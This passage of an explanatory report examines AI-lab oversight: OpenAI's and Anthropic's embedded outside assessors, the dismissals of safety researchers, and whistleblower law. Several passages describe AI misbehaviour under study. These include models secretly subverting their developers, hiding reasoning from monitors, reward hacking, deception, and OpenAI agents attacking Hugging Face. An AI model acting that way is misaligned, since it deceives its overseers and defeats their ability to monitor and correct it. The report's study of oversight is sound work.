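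OpenAI has confirmed the hold, but the details of the January meeting are less certain. The unanimous objection, the remark about suicide and the 12 per cent error rate all come from the Journal's report, and The Decoder does not name a source for any of them. It is also unclear whether the members formally voted or all objected during the briefing. The investors' and employees' reasons also come from press reports that do not name the people involved.

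Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reports that OpenAI had not set a launch date for ChatGPT's adult-content option by 6 September. ChatGPT continued to refuse requests for erotic content. The plan is on hold, as Axon's drone was, and OpenAI has kept the option of returning to it.

### What OpenAI's embedded assessors may see

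A council that only occasionally meets learns about a product from the people who want to launch it. An *embedded assessor*, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to internal models and staff, can look for evidence directly. Embedding assessors was the first step in Amodei's September plan for slowing AI development. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

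On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The agreements differ considerably. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, assessors may receive unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers responsible.

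| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
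| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's task comes closest to checking a safety case. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Mills's sources would dispute the last claim, since they describe models that hide their reasoning. If Apollo found it false, an OpenAI employee who wanted to hold back a release would have independent evidence for the objection.

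Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and judge how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (getting a reward by cheating). If they find a flaw, every reviewer who relies on those tests will benefit. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

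Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, because the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but if Goodfire might sell to OpenAI later, it has a reason to stay on good terms.

### Talking to staff and publishing the results

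The rules on who may talk to outside assessors matter to anyone inside OpenAI who disagrees with a release. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI keeps a list of employees approved to speak with the assessors. If an engineer who is not on the list wants to tell Apollo that managers dismissed a warning about a model, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who is afraid of managers is unlikely to go further.

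If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can hear the engineer's account but may not be free to publish it. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can use information from such a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the missing information was.

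This rule has reasonable grounds, since a remark over lunch may be wrong and a published rumour about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But it also makes the company the first judge of whether its own employee is telling the truth. Apollo's best remedy is to find documents or test results that support the employee's account, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

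Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on testing, internal use and the chance of detecting subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The employees in Mills's account were worried about those models, so the public may not learn the findings most relevant to the dispute.

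If the work began in mid-November, Apollo would finish in about mid-March 2027. OpenAI could train or release several models before then. The announced tasks don't include reviewing a particular release and recommending whether it should go ahead, so an assessor who found a serious problem would have to rely on OpenAI's staff, or eventually on readers of the report, to act on it.

### Does this keep Altman's promise?

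thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of access like an employee's. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read Slack, where staff talk to one another, and they can speak only to certain people. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In Amodei's version of the pledge, that check came first in the list of an embedded evaluator's duties.

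Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar objection when she spoke to NPR. By her reading, only two of the four assessors could talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees tell outsiders what they have missed. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni may have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support his description.

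Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article cites a footnote in which OpenAI itself acknowledged that the work it agreed with METR was narrower than what METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

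An earlier investigation shows that assessors also need enough time to make use of deep access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined what had happened. They first had two days at OpenAI and eventually had six. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' work often left out key details or was wrong and overconfident.

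OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

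That reply is a fair defence of the agreements as a first attempt, but it does not show that they fulfil the pledge. A four-month project is not ongoing, and ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to most colleagues. In its announcement, OpenAI presents the work as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed with five other companies in September. The Accord requires independent assessment of safety controls, which these agreements may well provide. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and worries that the company is retreating from it.

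### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic had given METR more access a month earlier. Six METR employees have offices at the company, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An Anthropic engineer with the same story should therefore find it much easier to speak to an assessor.

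METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot block them but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. CNA relays that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations. The day before the announcement, METR published its own list of conditions, which included private interviews with staff.

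Only METR has this arrangement. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR's arrangement is therefore the most comparable to OpenAI's, while SecureBio has less freedom to publish than OpenAI gives Apollo.

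Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine the secret material and tell the public what they conclude. This works only if the public trusts the evaluators, and some people do not.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

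SE Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the terms. The publication rights answer part of the objection, because METR can embarrass the company even though it cannot give it orders. The point about ending access still applies, because METR's staff know that if they write a harsh report, they could lose the best view anyone outside the company has of its models. They may be somewhat cautious in order to keep that access.

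### Terms that differ

The arrangements can be compared on four points.

| | Axon's board | OpenAI's Expert Council | OpenAI's assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Axon set up the board | OpenAI | OpenAI, which can also approve many team members | Anthropic chose METR |
| When they are involved | Before Axon announced a plan, under the board's rules | Regular meetings; on adult mode, after OpenAI had decided to proceed | During training and internal use, for a limited time | Ongoing |
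| What they may publish | Reports on the products they review | No right announced | Findings, with redactions and different limits for each assessor | Findings, with narrow redactions |
| What the company must answer | No duty to follow advice | No duty announced | It may refuse to confirm what staff said, but Apollo can report the refusal | No duty to follow advice, but METR can dispute redactions |

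Each company chose its own advisers, and because none of these bodies reports to a regulator, as a medical advisory committee may, the company also decides what to do with the advice. A company that wants outsiders to believe a favourable report could let someone else choose the team, or at least give up its right to reject individual members. It could also appoint advisers for a fixed term and agree not to end the term early because of what they find.

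**Payment** is harder to compare because neither the Axon members' statement nor OpenAI's announcement of its council mentions it. OpenAI set out the terms for its earlier outside testers in a November 2025 post, *strengthening safety with external testing*. A summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures indicates that OpenAI paid the testers in money or computing power regardless of what they found. Paying on those terms removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an assessor who needs another contract next year still has a reason to be agreeable.

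Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has an interest in AI being released. Anthropic admits there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. If every developer paid into a fund and someone else chose which assessors to pay, a company would at least be unable to cut off a critic's income.

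**Consultation.** Axon's written rules were the best, because they required the company to consult the board before announcing such a plan, but Smith ignored them and the board could not enforce them. OpenAI's council heard about adult mode three months after Altman had announced it, when changing course would have meant retracting a public promise. An adviser should hear about a product while the company can still drop it quietly. Embedded assessors have an advantage because they can see a model during training, but only if their agreement covers that model.

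The Axon members got most of their power from being able to publish. They could explain what they had advised and what the company had done instead, and Axon paused the project within days. The public learned of the Expert Council's objection from a newspaper, about two months after the January meeting. If members had been free to publish a short statement, OpenAI would have had to defend the plan in January, and readers would not have to rely on unnamed sources to learn what the experts thought. However, executives may show less to advisers who can publish, which is why the agreements with METR and Apollo cover redactions in such detail.

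**A duty to answer** is the term most neglected in these arrangements. Apollo's right to report a refusal comes closest, but it concerns evidence and does not require OpenAI to respond to a recommendation. A company could promise to answer advice in writing before it goes ahead, and to publish both the advice and the reply. Smith would then have had to explain why armed drones in schools were acceptable when most of his board had opposed a small police pilot. He could have broken that promise, as he broke the promise to consult, but anyone looking for the reply would have noticed that it was missing.

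## What dissent costs and what protects the dissenter

The nine members who left Axon's board lost a title and some influence, but they had careers elsewhere. An employee who recommends a hold can lose a salary, shares worth several years' pay and the access that made the advice useful. Fear of these losses can keep reviewers quiet, and the earlier example of five reviewers showed that a committee misses far more dangers when its members don't speak up.

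### How each cost works

Most US employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't one the law forbids. An employee who suspects retaliation usually has to find out the managers' real reason and then prove it.

**Lost equity** can cost more than lost wages. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. An engineer granted $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years loses $2.5 million if the company dismisses her after 18 months. If the company is private, she may also struggle to sell the rest, because employees usually depend on the company to arrange a sale.

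An adviser who leaves also loses access to information. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. He could no longer examine new models or ask colleagues about strange test results, and what he knew would soon be out of date. Managers can also cut off an adviser who stays, by leaving them out of meetings or giving their computing power to another team. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power.

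**Isolation** is harder to document. Colleagues may avoid an adviser whom managers distrust, which leaves the adviser with less information to base a warning on. Jasmine Wang, who was dismissed with Korbak, said that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit her and the others.

**Legal risk** continues after the job ends because confidentiality agreements still apply. A former employee who reveals a trade secret can face a lawsuit. US federal law grants immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity may not cover a warning about a dangerous model, because releasing one can be legal.

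### How often employers retaliate

The best-known figure on what happens to dissenters comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own name, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

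That figure does not measure the risk of raising a concern at work, because the researchers started from frauds that became public and could not count warnings that managers quietly acted on. Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns. Managers fix the problems raised by 900 of them and punish none of those employees. The other 100 go public, and 82 are punished. A study of public cases would find a rate of 82 per cent, although only 8.2 per cent of those who spoke up were punished. The researchers also relied on employees' own accounts of why they had suffered.

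Surveys include people whose concerns never made the news. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2021), an American association of compliance professionals, surveyed more than 14,000 workers in ten countries for *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace*. Among US workers who had reported misconduct, 79 per cent said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44 per cent in 2017. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in three years, and some of the rise may reflect who answered or what they counted as retaliation. The figure includes both coldness from a manager and dismissal, and nobody checked whether reporting misconduct caused either.

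Neither figure is specific to AI developers. Finding problems is the job of safety staff, which should make routine objections safer for them than for an accountant who stumbles on a fraud. But it may not help them once they challenge a launch that executives want or talk to someone outside the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The threat of losing it was unusually strong because he had already earned it.

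After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which both sides promise not to criticise each other, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

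In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements with employees were illegal. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal right to compensation for reporting wrongdoing, according to Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024). The commission would not say whether it had received a complaint. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. But when Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked for the agreements that summer, the company did not immediately provide them.

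Former employees can now criticise OpenAI without risking their vested shares under those terms. They still cannot reveal confidential information, and a convincing warning often needs some. A researcher can say that a model is dangerous but cannot describe the test that showed it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which several of them signed anonymously. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

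### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, opposed the plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of those objections. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the discrimination allegation.

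Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The short interval is consistent with retaliation, but a colleague could also have made an honest complaint in the same few weeks. OpenAI later put the product on hold, which suggests that her objections had some merit but is not evidence about why the company dismissed her. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other employees from objecting, because they can see that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

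### Wang, Balesni and Korbak

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Each had recently been publicly critical of the company's direction or the pace of AI development. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The fullest account of events is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, people at several AI companies discussed designs for new models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Such models might be more capable but harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal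 channel whose members included Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

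On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but within weeks OpenAI was looking for a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers and others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

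OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company cited "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken policies more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

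**The researchers deny** every part of the charge that they know about. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to her, she had needed the access for earlier work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the public without a specific reason for Wang's dismissal.

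The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published an open letter on 8 October. It went to members of the board, its Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers recommended that OpenAI keep the promise to embed outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and keep open the conversation between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on working with such groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say they acted within the norms of the time and dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives.

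A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. Its later conduct is better evidence, but is mixed. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it signed an agreement with METR, though a narrower one than METR wanted. OpenAI's list of employees approved to speak to assessors gives the researchers the clarity they asked for, but it also restricts the conversation they hoped to protect.

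OpenAI has not publicly identified any secret that the three disclosed, and nobody has shown who gave The Information its story. Greenblatt denies being the source. It is also not known whether OpenAI kept other employees who used Signal in the same way but had not criticised the company. If it did, that would be strong evidence of retaliation.

The choice of suspects is weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem. People who argue for outside oversight also tend to talk to outsiders, so an honest search for a leak would probably reach many of the same people as a campaign against critics. The three simultaneous dismissals also came from one investigation, so they aren't independent signs of retaliation. But OpenAI has asked the public and its own staff to accept a serious charge without details. thezvi suggests that it may be staying silent because giving details made it look worse in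 the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he maintains that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. His account is second-hand, and he has a grievance. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's decision was justified, because staff who don't know what the three did can't be sure of avoiding it. Mills's sources still spoke to Axios in November, though anonymously, so fear may have changed where staff raised concerns more than whether they raised them.

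### Arguing inside, resigning and signing together

An employee who **argues inside** the company keeps their job, access to the evidence and a chance to influence a particular release. But they usually have to keep the disagreement private, and the company can reject their advice without the public learning of it. Staying is not always safe. Balesni took his proposal to colleagues, an executive and a board member, and by his account got permission before sharing it outside the company.

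An employee who resigns in public can speak more freely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, days after METR reported on the Hugging Face attack. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which made his sincerity harder to question. Lawmakers and many others outside the field noticed. However, an employee can resign only once, and Coxon could no longer examine Anthropic's next model or object to its release.

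Resignations also weaken the people who stay. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, two of them reportedly dismissed. Ten researchers and policy staff had been credited on a Superalignment grants announcement the previous December, and only three were still at the company. Each departure may have been a reasonable choice, but together they left fewer people to argue against the next release.

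**Signing together** spreads the risk. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 signatories at launch, and Wang later put the total at 1,386. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier AI companies.

A hypothetical example shows why it helps to have more signatories. Suppose a company would dismiss at most three of them, chosen at random, because losing more would disrupt its work. Dismissal would cost a signatory $600,000, and each signatory would accept an expected loss of up to $20,000 to see the letter published.

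| Signatories | Chance of dismissal | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | $600,000 |
| 30 | 10% | $60,000 |
| 90 | 3.3% | $20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $6,000 |

In this example, employees would sign only if they expected at least 90 signatures in total. If 300 employees agree with the letter but each expects only 30 to sign, none will. An organiser can solve this by collecting names in confidence and publishing them only once 90 people have signed. But a company that wanted to punish someone would look for the organiser rather than choose at random, so the organiser's risk might stay high however many people signed.

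The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had further protection because Pachocki and Amodei also signed. OpenAI could hardly punish an engineer for signing the same text as its chief scientist. Signing did not protect Wang from dismissal on other grounds, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI dismissed her for signing.

The appeal to the US government was vague because so many people signed it. More than 1,000 people from competing companies cannot publish confidential test results, and they are unlikely to agree on whether to hold back a particular model. The appeal left each company free to proceed with its next release.

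Acting in large numbers protects people, whatever they are asking for. In November 2023, 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, whom it had just dismissed. When almost everyone signs, refusing becomes riskier than signing. Transformer notes that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appear not to have signed. All four had left OpenAI by the following May, but nothing shows that they left because of the letter.

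### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law with whistleblower rules written for frontier AI developers. It protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, provided they reasonably believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

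Under the first ground, an employee of a large developer can report a breach of its published safety framework as a violation of law, because the developer is legally required to follow that framework. If the framework leaves everything to executives' judgement, the employee has much less to report.

If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter.

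New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section. Employees in the state can instead use section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which covers any industry. It protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they don't work on safety and nobody has broken a law. In most cases they must make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

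In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The directive covers nearly everyone who learns of a breach through work, and its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A worker who reasonably believes that a developer has not done so can report a breach, although how much reduction is enough is open to dispute. Member states provide the remedies through national law. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the EU's AI Office, but if fired would probably have to seek reinstatement in an American court.

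The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. The bill covers reports of security weaknesses that could let others steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. According to the text on the US Congress website, employees could make these reports to regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress. The bill also covers reports to a manager, and it would forbid demotion, threats, harassment and blacklisting as well as dismissal.

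| Law | Who is covered | Which disclosures | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers' employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Court orders and legal fees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay and, in some cases, punitive damages |
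| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Breaches of the act | Employer and authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Reinstatement and double back pay |

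Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That route stalled on 14 July, when a 50 to 46 Senate vote fell short of what was needed to open debate on the defence bill, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. In late September Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

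*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the final defence bill at the end of November. If the whistleblower terms are not added and Congress does not pass the separate bill before its session ends in early January, a sponsor will have to reintroduce that bill.

The bill offers no reward for reporting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the government often pays people who report false claims, and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap suggests that rewards matter. A reward can partly make up for a lost career, while double back pay may not cover years of lost equity. Rewards could also encourage weak claims, and if a danger has not yet caused a loss, there is no fine from which to pay a reward.

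### Lawful decisions that may be dangerous

OpenAI's rules allow its chief executive to accept a risk against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so an employee who thinks such a decision reckless may have no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned the government, since federal law has no general protection for private-sector workers and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 might not have helped either, because an attack on one company's systems may not amount to a catastrophe.

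Beiermeister's objections show the same gap. Her concerns were about minors and a product for adults. The danger to some users is real, but it is unlikely to count as a single catastrophic incident. A "substantial and specific danger" standard would suit such a warning better. She would still have to show that the warning led to her dismissal, which OpenAI would still deny.

In the October case, OpenAI objected to the researchers' dealings with Greenblatt and METR. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists private evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report. A researcher would therefore have no general right under either to tell METR about a dangerous design, even though developers now invite outside assessors to look for danger. Both would cover some warnings given inside the company, so a court could examine whether those warnings contributed to the dismissals.

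### Telling a leak from a warning

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its designs. A competitor could use them to catch up, and a foreign government could use them to build a similar model with fewer safeguards. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR because of the risk of leaks.

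Disappearing messages put an employer in a harder position because it cannot investigate a conversation that has been deleted. Korbak replies that using them is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Both points are reasonable, and a rule announced beforehand would have settled the matter. If companies had to excuse every leak made in the name of safety, they might show sensitive evidence to fewer employees, leaving fewer people able to object.

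A company can protect its secrets and still tell people what they are accused of. OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private, but the three already know any secret they are supposed to have shared, so a written charge given only to them would reveal nothing new.

A fair procedure would begin before anyone was suspected, with a list of the outsiders staff may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the channels they may use. If the company later suspected a leak, it could suspend the employee's access immediately but keep paying them and let their shares continue to vest. That would protect the secret without punishing someone who might be innocent. The company would then state in writing what information it believed the employee had shared, with whom and when, and which rule this broke.

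Someone outside the employee's chain of command should decide the case, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee or an outside arbitrator bound to secrecy. They would ask whether the recipient was authorised, whether the employee shared more than the warning required, and how the company had treated others who did the same. If the employee had recently recommended a hold or raised a safety concern, the company would have to meet California's standard by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

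These questions would usually give a clear answer. An engineer who sends a journalist the design of a new model has leaked it, even if they did it out of fear for public safety. Telling an authorised assessor that the monitors missed an attack is a warning, however much it embarrasses the company.

The October dispute centred on the hard case, where the secret is itself the danger. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning unreadable, nobody can fully explain the risk without describing the architecture. A company could prepare by clearing at least one outside assessor or government official to hear about such designs and telling every employee who that person is.

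## Why the same warning is believed from one adviser and not another

A warning can reach the right person and still fail because that person does not believe it. Executives can rarely repeat the tests behind a recommendation to hold a release, so they judge it partly by who makes it. They may ignore a safety officer who opposed the last five releases, but stop the release at once when the head of product raises the same concern.

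Preferring advisers who share your leaning can be rational. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) modelled a decision-maker who wants the best outcome but has only imperfect advice. He found that in some reasonable circumstances this person should prefer like-minded advisers, even if biased advice is no cheaper or more pleasant to hear.

Suppose 1,000 AI systems come up for release and 200 of them are unsafe. A cautious adviser recommends holding 95 per cent of the unsafe systems and 60 per cent of the safe ones. An adviser inclined to release recommends holding 50 per cent of the unsafe systems and 2 per cent of the safe ones.

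| Recommendation | Unsafe systems | Safe systems | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious adviser: hold | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| Cautious adviser: release | 10 | 320 | 3% |
| Release-minded adviser: hold | 100 | 16 | 86% |
| Release-minded adviser: release | 100 | 784 | 11% |

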